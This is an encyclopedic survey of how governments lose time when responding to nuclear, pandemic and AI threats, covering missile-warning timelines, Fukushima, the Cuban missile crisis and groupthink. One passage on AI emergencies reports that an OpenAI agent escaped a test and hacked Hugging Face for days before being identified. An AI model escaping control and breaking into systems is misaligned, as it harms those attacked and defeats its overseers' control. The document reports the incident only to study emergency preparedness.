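# Bureaucratic and coordination failures in government responses to existential technology threats

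## From warning to action: the steps and the time available

An existential technology threat is a technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), that could kill or permanently disempower most of humanity. Governments would respond to such a threat through their existing duty officers, reporting rules, chains of approval, and agencies that answer to different ministers but have to act together at short notice. Bureaucratic failure occurs when officials lose time or information in this process, for example because a warning sits in the wrong office or someone who could act waits for permission that nobody is there to give. Researchers study these failures through nuclear alerts, the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Fukushima reactor accident, a mistaken missile alert in Hawaii, the COVID-19 pandemic, several AI incidents of 2026 and a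 long record of crisis exercises.

### The steps of a response

A response starts when a person or an instrument detects a sign of danger. Someone then has to judge whether the sign is real and notify the officials who can act on it. Those officials authorise an action, often through an authorisation chain, the sequence of people who must approve it before anyone may act. Several bodies usually have to coordinate to carry out the action. The last step is correction, which means recalling an order, withdrawing an alert, or dropping a measure that does harm.

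Specialists divide the sequence into different steps. For emergencies in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, response and recovery, and matches them to the cycle that computer-security teams use for incidents. Public-health agencies list detection, notification and early response. Neither list includes authorisation as a separate step, which matters because asking for permission also takes time. Gruetzemacher does, however, reserve the harshest measure, an emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, for "the highest level of political authorization".

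In practice, responses also repeat steps. The encyclopedia entry *Crisis Management* (2014) explains that scholars divide a crisis into "occasions for decision", the moments when people in authority must make a choice. At each one, officials judge and authorise again, using what they have learned since the last.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of a threat and the last moment at which action still helps. A response works only if the delays at all the steps fit inside it:

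detection + judgement + notification + authorisation + execution ≤ time budget

The time available is counted from the first sign of a threat, whether or not anybody notices it, so slow detection uses up time like any other delay. Because the delays add up, a minute saved at any step helps equally, and a quick decision cannot save a response if the message took too long to arrive. Officials can sometimes run two steps at once, for instance by alerting crews while a leader is still deliberating, so that only the longer delay counts toward the total.

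The time available to respond is best documented for missile attack. The steps below follow *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a minute-by-minute account by Bruce Blair, a former US launch officer, of how the United States would respond to a Russian launch.

| Step | What happens | Minutes after the Russian launch |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A US infra-red satellite picks up the missile's hot plume | 1 |
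| Judge | Early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | 4 |
| Notify | If confidence is medium or high, officers reach the president and any available advisers, then brief the president on the options | 4 to 10 |
| Authorise | The president deliberates, picks an option and proves his or her identity with codes | 10 to 17.5 |
| Carry out | The Pentagon war room sends the order; crews check it and unlock the missiles | 18 to 22 |
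| | Missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 |
| Budget ends | Russian warheads begin to land | 27 to 30 |

The timeline leaves almost no slack. The last American missile leaves its silo at about the moment the first Russian warhead could arrive, and the president has about seven minutes of the half hour to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the president's time at under ten minutes, including time to absorb the information, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, allows at best two or three minutes just to weigh the options. In Blair's account, ground radars confirm the attack only between minutes 10 and 15, so the second kind of evidence arrives after the president has begun to deliberate. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, nobody can countermand the order once it has gone out, which leaves no time to correct a mistake.

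This time limit applies to land-based missiles, and it depends on policy as well as flight times because the United States keeps the option of firing those missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing at 35 to 40 minutes, after the first detonations, and bombers release their weapons hours later. A president willing to rely on those forces would have longer to think. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes an intermediate proposal, "decide under attack", in which the president decides to retaliate but orders the military to wait until a set time.

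Operators of a failing reactor have hours to act. When the earthquake of March 11, 2011 struck, the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel gives off heat after shutdown and operators have to keep cooling it. The tsunami then flooded the emergency generators. According to the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station (NPS) Accident* (2013), Unit 1 lost all cooling, while Units 2 and 3 ran for a time on cooling systems that need no AC power. Staff worked to bring in water with fire pumps, held back in part by the possibility of another tsunami. Water injection stopped for about 14 hours at Unit 1 and about 6.5 hours at Units 2 and 3, and the fuel in all three melted. The melting suggests that staff had less time than these gaps to restore the water, though hidden bypasses in the piping also diverted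 water once it was flowing.

The time limit for responding to a spreading virus is less definite, at days or perhaps a few weeks, with no clear cutoff. Health agencies have instead adopted the 7-1-7 target, under which a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early actions (including laboratory confirmation and setting up a coordination mechanism) within 7 days of notification. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* bases these numbers on incubation periods and past performance. Across 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, the median was 8 days to detection and 3 to notification. A country that meets the target has therefore done well by historical standards, but whether it has acted in time depends on the virus.

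Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the rule to 41 health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Median times were close to the targets, at 6 days for detection, 0 days for notification and 8 days for response. But only 54% of events met the detection target, 71% the notification target and 49% the response target, and 27% met all three. Most obstacles to detection arose in clinics and communities, especially when health workers did not suspect the disease. Obstacles to notification and response arose most often in municipal, district and state offices.

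Nobody can say how much time there would be to respond to an AI emergency, because neither the start nor the end of that period is fixed. No single signal marks the start, as a satellite's detection of a missile launch can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead grades warnings by severity, from sporadic anomalies in deployed systems at Level 2 to a collapse of control mechanisms, with few ways left to contain the harm, at Level 5. Somebody has to decide which of these counts as the first sign of an emergency, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for that in AI companies' published safety frameworks. The last chance to act is also hard to place. RAND warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain control over significant resources before anyone detects the risk,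 in which case that chance would come before the alarm.

The time available to act after a warning could be almost any length. Gruetzemacher's scenarios include cascades, in which AI systems set one another off faster than people can intervene, as in a stock-market flash crash, and "slow capture", in which a society takes years to lose control as it comes to depend on AI and its own skills wither. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 was written by over 100 experts, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Its conclusion, as Computer Weekly summarised it, was that AI systems could not yet bring about a loss of control and that the evidence did not show when or how they might. That July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent did in hours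 what would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. OpenAI took about a week to realise that the agent was its own, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

### False alarms and missed warnings

The people who judge a warning sign can raise a false alarm about a threat that does not exist, or miss a warning by failing to recognise a real threat or report it in time.

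Reducing false alarms usually raises the risk of missing a real attack, and vice versa. In Blair's timeline, the early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence, and officers call the president for medium or high. If they called only for high, fewer false alarms would reach the president, but so would fewer warnings of real attacks that the sensors had detected poorly. Wherever a harmless event and an attack can produce the same reading, no cut-off can prevent both errors.

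Even a very good sensor produces mostly false alarms when the threat is very rare. Suppose that one suspicious event in a thousand is a real attack, and that a sensor flags every real attack and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. Out of a thousand events it will flag the attack and about ten harmless ones, so a flagged event has roughly a one-in-eleven chance of being real.

Whether to act on such a chance depends on how much damage each error would do. If F is the damage from acting on a false alarm and M the damage from ignoring a real threat, acting is the better bet once the probability that the threat is real exceeds F / (F + M). If ignoring the threat would be 99 times worse than a needless response, officials should act at any probability above 1%. Waking a minister does little harm, so the threshold for doing it is very low. A nuclear launch would be a catastrophe if the alarm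 were false. So would the infrastructure shutdown that Gruetzemacher describes, which would likely disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. The threshold for these responses is therefore high, and Gruetzemacher concedes that the evidence needed to meet it may not come quickly.

Better information reduces both errors. So does waiting for a second, independent source, but waiting uses up the time available. A study for Congress by the Institute for Defense Analyses records two fears about the American launch process: that a president might launch on a false warning, and that pressure to respond quickly after an adversary's real nuclear use might lead to miscalculation. Officials can also lower F by choosing an action they can undo. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that false positives erode the credibility of a warning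 rule and create pressure to relax it, while false negatives let harm build up undetected. Over time, relaxing the rule after too many false alarms makes missed warnings more likely.

### The limits of the cases

Nobody has measured how often governments would make these errors in an existential emergency, since no existential catastrophe has happened. The evidence comes from smaller disasters and near misses. The Fukushima disaster ruined reactors at one plant. The Hugging Face break-in had limited immediate consequences, and Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many called it a "warning shot". Extrapolating from events of this size to ones many thousands of times worse is guesswork, and officials may behave differently when they believe everything is at stake.

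The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody investigated and published. No rule obliged OpenAI to release as much detail as it did, as Platformer noted, and armed forces keep many of their own mishaps secret. In the outbreak study by Bochner and colleagues, the participating countries chose the 41 events to represent their main risks from those with available data, and the analysis excluded any event without complete dates for emergence, detection and notification. Outbreaks with poor records probably had poor responses too, so the true share that meets the 7-1-7 target may be lower than 27%. By contrast, official inquiries exaggerate how often governments fail, because they follow failures, while a warning that everyone handled well leaves few records. The record also cannot include a false alarm that ended in general nuclear war, because few people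 would have been left to study it.

Cases like these can show how a step fails, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. There is even less evidence for AI. Mengesha argues that nuclear safety and disease control developed their coordination through decades of practice, but that AI's shorter response times and higher stakes make learning this way undesirable or infeasible.

### Hermann's definition of a crisis

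The political scientist Charles Hermann complained of a similar problem more than fifty years ago. Scholars wrote detailed histories of single crises, but each new crisis displaced the last, and general knowledge did not accumulate. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), he proposed defining a class of situations that researchers could compare. He defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, restricts the time they have to respond before the situation changes, and takes them by surprise.

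Each property is a matter of degree, and Hermann drew them as the three dimensions of a cube whose corners are ideal types. A crisis combines high threat, short time and surprise. If the threat is high and time is short but officials anticipated the situation, the response is "reflexive", because they have probably prepared a plan and lack the time to alter it much. A missile warning is closer to this type than to a crisis, because governments have planned for it in detail. Low threat, ample time and surprise produce "inertia", in which offices pass the matter around and none commits itself. Early and ambiguous signs of an AI emergency could easily be handled this way.

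Hermann's "short time" could last several days. President Truman took five days to commit ground troops to Korea in June 1950, and President Kennedy took about a week to announce the blockade of Cuba in 1962. Hermann argued that leaders respond to the time they think they have. *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers* (Margaret Hermann and Dayton, 2014), a study of 81 cases, supports him, finding that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they decided. Other scholars have replaced surprise with uncertainty in defining a crisis. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) quotes a 1989 definition that includes serious threat, time pressure and "highly uncertain circumstances", which better fits a danger that experts have long predicted but do not yet understand.

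One of Hermann's hypotheses is that in a crisis the highest officials make the decision and can ignore the usual bureaucratic procedures, because time is short and they can commit the whole government. That may describe Truman's week, but it does not describe the seven minutes in Blair's timeline, when the president chooses from options that others wrote, on a conference call that others convened, and can act only through a code check and a message format that others designed.

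## How routines and bargaining limit what leaders can choose

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s, mostly over one case, about how much freer leaders are when they have days to decide, unlike the president in Blair's timeline. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy deliberated for about a week before he announced a naval blockade. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, chose this case because it looked like a clear example of rational choice, in which a few people met in private, with the nation at risk and the president's full attention. If routines and office politics mattered even here, they probably matter in most decisions.

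### Allison's three models

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) described three ways of explaining what a government does. RAND circulated the paper, and Allison developed it into an article in 1969 and a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

The rational model treats a country as one person who has goals, lists the options, estimates their consequences and picks the best. An analyst using it explains the Soviet missiles in Cuba by looking for a goal that would make putting them there sensible. The routines model, which Allison called "organizational process", treats a government's actions as the output of large organisations that carry on much as they did before the problem arose. The bargaining model, or "bureaucratic politics", explains those actions as the result of a contest among officials with different jobs, information and ambitions, which may be a result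 none of them wanted.

Allison compares the three models to ways of explaining a chess game when viewers can see only the moves on a screen. Most viewers would assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, a viewer might suspect that a loose alliance of departments moves the pieces, each by its own fixed routine, or that several players with different aims bargain over every move. Allison thought a full account of the blockade would draw on all three models. He expected the routines model to best explain how governments carry out orders, and the bargaining model to best explain choices that split the leadership.

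The models predict different failures when time is short. In the rational model, a hurried government chooses in the same way but with worse information. In the routines model, it can only do what its organisations were already able to do. In the bargaining model, a deadline favours people who arrive with a firm proposal. Allison observes that confident players overpower uncertain ones, and that those who hesitate lose their chance to influence the decision.

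### How organisations handle a problem

The routines model has several parts, and each affects how quickly a government can respond.

Governments divide problems among specialised organisations. In the United States, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Defense Department military matters and the CIA intelligence. This lets specialists work on each part, but each organisation also comes to care about its own budget, staff and mission, and important problems rarely fit inside one organisation. In an emergency, each organisation is likely to start promptly on the work it sees as its own, while work that falls between two organisations is delayed.

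People in each organisation follow standard operating procedures, which are fixed routines for familiar situations. Allison gives the example of a football quarterback, who has no time to instruct each player and so calls a play that all eleven have practised. Such procedures give better results on average than treating every case afresh, and they help an organisation respond quickly to emergencies that resemble its training. But they often lead people to handle unusual cases slowly or wrongly.

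For large tasks such as mobilising an army, organisations combine procedures into programmes. Each organisation has only a few programmes and cannot change them much at short notice. Allison notes that Tsar Nicholas II had two choices in 1914, full mobilisation or none, because the Russian army had no programme for a partial one. A leader who wants an option that has no programme will either get the nearest existing one or lose time while staff write a new one.

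If no programme fits, people search for a solution, first near the symptom and then near what they already do. They aim to remove the immediate discomfort, so they rarely compare many options. A short deadline should make them stop searching even sooner and settle for a small variation on existing practice.

Allison concludes that the best prediction of what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. He draws on Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. By December 7, 1941 the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning, news that Japan had changed its codes and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. The Navy still did the same things that day as it had the day before. In the Philippines, American forces had nine hours' warning of an air attack, which was enough time to respond, but they had no routine for using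 it. General MacArthur had ordered the heavy bombers to a safer airfield after an earlier warning, but nobody had finished moving them.

### The late discovery of the missiles

Allison used the routines model to explain why the United States did not find the missiles until mid-October 1962, although they had begun arriving in September. American intelligence on Cuba came from four sources, each with its own delays.

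Refugees supplied many reports of missiles in Cuba, most of them worthless. The CIA's file of such reports for 1959 alone, before the Soviet Union had sent any weapons there, was five inches thick, and officers in Florida took about two weeks to check and compare new ones. Analysts who tracked shipping noticed that two Soviet freighters with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water, and correctly inferred a bulky cargo. They also knew that the Soviet Union was short of ships, so its use of these two did not strike them as odd.

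Agents in Cuba had to pass their reports through an intermediary, and a sighting typically took 9 to 12 days to reach Washington. On September 12 an agent saw the rear of a strategic missile on a road. His report reached CIA headquarters on September 21, two days after the heads of the intelligence agencies approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Allison argues that faster reporting would have put the agents in danger.

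The best source of intelligence on Cuba was the U-2, a spy plane that photographed the ground from a height of 14 miles. On September 5 a U-2 over western Cuba found anti-aircraft missile sites close to completion, and on September 9 a U-2 on loan to Taiwan was lost over mainland China. The interagency committee that approved U-2 flights then met. Its members feared that losing another plane would cause an international outcry and end the flights. In Allison's account the committee decided that planes should enter Cuban airspace only briefly and should concentrate on the eastern half of the island, whereas the nuclear missiles were going into the western half.

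By early October several clues pointed to western Cuba, among them an officer's observation that the anti-aircraft sites there formed the same trapezoid as sites guarding strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. On October 4 the committee decided to send a plane, but ten days passed before one photographed the area. The State Department pressed for less risky methods, such as drones. The Defense Department wanted an Air Force officer in uniform at the controls in case Cuban defences shot the plane down, while the CIA insisted that intelligence flights were its job and that its U-2s were better at avoiding missiles. The Air Force won, and its pilots had to learn to fly the CIA's aircraft. A U-2 took the photographs on October 14.

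Allison did not think anyone had blundered badly. The September estimate was defensible on the evidence available, and the quarrel over the pilots was nearly inevitable because many jobs cross organisational boundaries. He wrote that the routines that found the missiles were "neither more nor less successful than they had been the previous month".

### What the declassified records change

*The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) draws on government files opened long after Allison wrote and gives a different account of the flights. Since the spring of 1962 the CIA had flown two U-2 missions a month over Cuba, each running the length of the island and back. On the morning of September 10 McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, gave the chairman of the U-2 committee 30 minutes to answer three questions, including whether anybody planning the flights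 might want to provoke an incident. By mid-afternoon Bundy had withdrawn approval for the remaining September flight.

At 5:45 that evening intelligence officials met Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, in Bundy's White House office. Rusk feared that losing a plane would bring condemnation abroad and calls at home for an invasion. Robert Kennedy at first wanted the flights to continue, and asked Rusk whether he had "no guts". But he gave way, and the meeting settled on Rusk's proposal to replace the single long flight with four short ones. Two would stay over international waters and two would cross small parts of central and eastern Cuba. President Kennedy approved the plan the next morning.

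The CIA's director, John McCone, had warned the president in August that the Soviet Union might be sending nuclear missiles, but he was in France on his honeymoon. His deputy, Marshall Carter, lacked his standing and accepted Rusk's plan. Carter's staff did not mention the change in their cables to France, and McCone learned how much the flights had been cut back only after he returned on September 24.

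Ordinary routines then made the delay worse. The CIA usually cancelled a flight if the forecast showed more than 25 percent cloud, and it was hurricane season. The president also expected the agency to finish the flights he had approved before it asked for more. The four short missions therefore took until October 7. Recognisable missile equipment had reached the area around San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on September 17 to 18, but photo analysts did not find it until October 15.

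| Period | Event | Allison's explanation | Holland's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10 to October 4 | No flights over western Cuba | The interagency committee wanted to protect the U-2 programme | Bundy and Rusk cut the flights, and Kennedy approved |
| October 4 to 9 | Officials discuss a western flight | State pressed for drones; the CIA and Air Force argued over who should fly | State won time for a study of alternatives to the U-2 |
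| October 9 to 14 | The flight waits | A possible engine failure, then a further dispute and pilot training | Bad weather forecasts and pilot training |

This contradicts much of Allison's explanation. The longest part of the delay began with a decision by the president's closest advisers, which he endorsed. The surveillance system was also clearly not working as it had the month before, when U-2s still flew the length of the island. Even in choosing an Air Force pilot, officials had a motive besides the rivalry that Allison stressed. They thought a cover story about a regular military pilot would be slightly easier to believe if the plane came down.

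But the routines model still explains why the decision caused such a long delay. Rusk wanted to lower the risk of a diplomatic incident, and there is no sign that he expected the cloud rule and the queue of approved flights to stretch the new schedule over four weeks. The bargaining model also fits the events fairly well. Bundy and Rusk distrusted the CIA because it had organised the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961. By late September CIA officers were so wary of the White House that they asked a colonel from the Defense Intelligence Agency to present their request to photograph San Cristóbal, so that it would not seem to come from the CIA.

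Allison missed this partly because the decision left little trace. After September 10 the CIA and the U-2 committee stopped requesting flights that they knew the White House would refuse, so Bundy could later say that the president had authorised every flight anyone requested. Allison relied heavily on congressional hearings and on books by journalists and former officials. Holland reports that the administration worked hard to obscure the gap, and that McCone went along in his testimony with the claim that the missiles had been found as early as was reasonably possible. An outsider using those sources would naturally attribute the gap to routine delays and squabbling agencies.

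The effect of the gap is harder to judge. Clouds might have obscured the view from a normal flight in late September, and Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis whom Holland quotes, argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would have changed nothing. Coffey (2013), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, a review in the CIA's own journal, accepts that Bundy and Rusk restricted the flights but asks why historians should spend so much effort on an intelligence failure that did not quite happen. Holland responds by considering a later discovery. On October 20 the CIA estimated that the San Cristóbal site could already be fully operational, so if the photographs had arrived about five days later, Kennedy would have had to plan against missiles that might be ready to fire.

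### What the week of deliberation was worth

Kennedy said afterwards that with less time, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did." Allison takes the remark from Arthur Schlesinger's history of the administration and applies it to the possibility that the photographs had come a week later. The events of that week support Kennedy's guess, though he was judging himself and had reason to be pleased with his decision. He favoured an air strike on Tuesday, October 16, the day he learned of the missiles. By Thursday evening, after argument among his advisers in the ExCom (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council), he had tentatively chosen the blockade.

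Kennedy's advisers still worked with options that organisations gave them. Kennedy wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which already had contingency plans for attacking Castro's Cuba, proposed up to 500 sorties against missile sites, airfields, storage depots and artillery. Its commanders said they could not promise to destroy more than 90 percent of the missiles in a limited strike, because they had classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that crews might move them first. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. The surgical strike became an option again, but the blockade had already begun. By luck, the mistake pushed Kennedy towards the more cautious course. A similar mistake could as easily have made the strike look safer than it was.

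Leaders again lost some control when the Navy carried out the blockade. According to published accounts, Kennedy had ordered the ships closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to think. Allison inferred from where a destroyer boarded a freighter that the ships had probably stayed on their original line, though he admits that the events are not entirely clear. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the Navy's chief what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, the admiral waved a copy of the Navy regulations at him.

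### Do presidents choose their own constraints?

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, accused Allison and like-minded scholars of giving leaders an excuse. He argued that elections make sense only if voters can hold somebody responsible for what a government does. If the bureaucratic "machine" makes policy, voters have no reason to punish a president for a failure such as the Vietnam War, and replacing him would change little.

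Krasner argues that presidents largely create the limits they complain about. They appoint the heads of departments, decide whose advice they hear, and can expand or shrink an agency's work. A department gets its way when the president is not paying attention, and what he attends to reflects his own values. Krasner also attacks the saying Allison used to sum up the bargaining model, "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials argue for whatever suits their department. In the ExCom, McNamara, who ran the Defense Department, at first opposed military action. Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, two of the most influential members, had no department's interests to defend in the matter.

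The photo gap was one of Krasner's examples, more than thirty years before Holland's article. He argued that the delay reflected the president's priorities, and that rivalry between agencies accounted for no more than five of the ten days in October. He believed that the interagency committee had made the September decision out of sensitivity to the president's needs. The declassified files tie the decision more closely to Kennedy than Krasner did, which strengthens his case.

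Krasner conceded that in a crisis, a president may have to accept options that he could have improved with more time. He also found Allison's account of the blockade persuasive and rather frightening, because the president had devoted nearly all his time to the operation and still could not fully control it. Krasner advised staying well away from situations in which one accident could be disastrous.

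Krasner's argument applies less well to existential emergencies because it depends on presidential attention, which takes time. Kennedy could question the Air Force's figures over several days, but a president with seven minutes cannot get a new option written. The argument can still support holding leaders responsible for the options they left in place when they had time to read the plans and change them.

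### Do the conclusions follow from the assumptions?

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, focused on the models' logic rather than the history and found that Allison's best-known conclusions did not follow from his assumptions.

The routines model starts from the idea that people have limited attention and therefore use simple rules. Allison infers that organisations behave in simple, predictable ways. Bendor and Hammond accept the starting point and reject the inference. One of their counterexamples is a rule under which each decision depends only on the one before:

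next value = k × value × (1 − value)

Simple rules can produce behavior that is hard to predict. Suppose each value x is followed by kx(1 − x). If k is 3.7 and the first value is 0.4, the next values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and 0.293, and they never settle down. Someone who saw only these numbers would probably think they were random, although the rule leaves nothing to chance. Chess is also hard to predict, though it has only six kinds of piece and a few permitted moves for each. Large agencies have so many rules that several may apply at once, and even someone who knows them all may be unable to tell which one an official will follow.

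Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison's forecast, that an organisation will do tomorrow what it did today, has to be tested case by case. They do not claim that any agency behaves like this equation. The forecast fits Pearl Harbor but not the U-2 flights of September 1962.

Bendor and Hammond think Allison undervalued routines. The scholars he drew on, above all Herbert Simon, thought routines let people of limited ability achieve together what none of them could do alone. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have gathered intelligence on the missiles in Cuba or run a blockade without routines. They attribute part of the difference to Allison comparing organisations with a perfectly rational person, while Simon compared them with a real one.

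An organisation can also be more reliable than any of its parts. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it set several teams to work separately on the same key component. If each of n teams has a probability p of success and the teams do not affect one another, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three teams work independently and each has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent. Scholars of dangerous technologies disagree about whether backups in complex systems are independent.

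Bendor and Hammond argue that the bargaining model includes so many influences, down to each official's personality, that it can accommodate almost any outcome. It also does not explain why a president would bargain with people he appointed and can dismiss. He might have to if they had powerful allies in Congress, or they might mislead him if they knew things he did not, but Bendor and Hammond see little sign of bargaining in Kennedy's ExCom. Its members may have wanted the same thing and disagreed about what would work. The final choice was the one Kennedy and his closest advisers had come to prefer, so it is hard to describe as a compromise that nobody intended.

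Allison anticipated some of this criticism. In his 1968 paper, he called his claims about organisations "tendencies" that hold "more or less", described each model as partial, and asked for detailed studies of particular agencies. These qualifications are a fair defence against the charge of overconfidence, but they make the models harder to refute. In 1999, he and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of the book and renamed the routines model "organizational behavior". Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that the new edition still did not explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unsolved.

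*Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War* (Monten and Bennett, 2010) tests explanations of crisis decisions on the American response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Monten and Bennett chose this case because several explanations should do well there. The president was deeply involved, the armed services were fighting over shrinking budgets, and each service had a strong culture of its own. President George H. W. Bush dominated the major decisions. He made public commitments with little consultation and set the goal of reversing the invasion, when he could have settled for protecting Saudi Arabia. Rivalry over budgets faded during the crisis and returned after it.

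The services' cultures had the most influence on how the military fought. They affected which targets came first in the air campaign and which weapons the services used. Marine officers pressed for a landing from the sea although casualties were likely to be high, and Air Force officers played down supporting troops on the ground. This fits Krasner's account of how leaders choose goals and Allison's account of what happens after they choose.

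The Gulf War is a single case, and Bush had more than five months between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the start of the bombing. Monten and Bennett say that presidents can shape the options only when time allows, and that organisations otherwise tend to fall back on existing procedures, incentives and habits. A shorter emergency should therefore leave more of the response to routine.

### Groupthink

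In a crisis, the president usually decides with a few people he has appointed. Monten and Bennett describe an argument that such a group relies more on persuasion than on bargaining, and they note that too much harmony among like-minded people can also be dangerous.

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives, a danger he called groupthink. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent, pressure dissenters, and shield the leader from unwelcome information. Janis thought this was most likely when a close-knit group is cut off from outside advice, its leader states a preference early, and it faces a serious threat without an orderly method for weighing options.

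Irving Janis's examples of failure included the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. He considered the Cuban missile crisis a success, in which many of the advisers who had endorsed the Bay of Pigs eighteen months earlier did far better. By then Kennedy had changed the procedure. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, brought in outside experts, and had Robert Kennedy and Sorensen challenge every proposal.

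Tests have supported only parts of Janis's groupthink theory. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams of students worked through an invented crisis. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders pushed their own view, but how close the members were made no difference. In 1979 Philip Tetlock compared leaders' public statements and found simpler reasoning in the cases that Janis had called groupthink. In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues had historical accounts of such decisions coded systematically. The results broadly matched Janis's sorting of cases into good and bad. Faults in the group's structure and procedure predicted groupthink reliably, but cohesion and outside threat did not.

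If that is right, a short deadline does not make groupthink inevitable among advisers, and a leader can reduce the risk by withholding his own opinion and asking for alternatives. The missile crisis suggests that this is not enough. The ExCom had the procedures that Janis admired, yet for a week it accepted the Air Force's mistaken claim about mobile missiles. At the September 10 meeting people disagreed openly, but the U-2 experts stopped objecting once Bundy and Rusk began drawing flight paths themselves. The committee's chairman later explained that good intelligence officers listen when men of such rank plan the routes.

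## Judging whether a warning is real

American officials had too little information about Cuba in 1962, but by 1979 the officers who watched for a Soviet missile attack had too much. They had to sort thousands of signals a year, nearly all of them harmless, and had a few minutes to judge any that looked dangerous. In November 1979 and June 1980, their own computers falsely showed an attack.

### The American warning procedure

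After the June 1980 alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a system that already combined the heat-sensing satellites and ground radars in Blair's timeline. An event that gives off heat like a rocket will rarely also produce a matching radar track, so each kind of sensor was a check on the other.

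The data went to four command posts. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, judged whether North America was under attack. Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and from the main radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The remaining sensors fed only NORAD, which analysed the data and sent its results to the other three. NORAD also continuously sent them a filler message to show that the lines worked. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

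When the data looked doubtful, the posts held a conference call at one of three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the four posts | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the four posts | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
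| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

If NORAD's confidence in an attack was medium or high, a threat assessment conference was to become a missile attack conference at once. Hart and Goldwater write that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

Routine calls were numerous because the satellites were sensitive. Computers and communications equipment also produced false messages. NORAD estimated that this happened two or three times a year, but it had no exact count because nobody had kept records of such errors before June 1980.

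Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with something the sensors had detected. At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon called William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three West Coast radars had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) explained in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have opened a wider call to Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records.

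Two days later the cause of the warning was still unknown. In *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, Odom (1979) wrote that a falling Soviet space object now seemed a less probable explanation. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the warning to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

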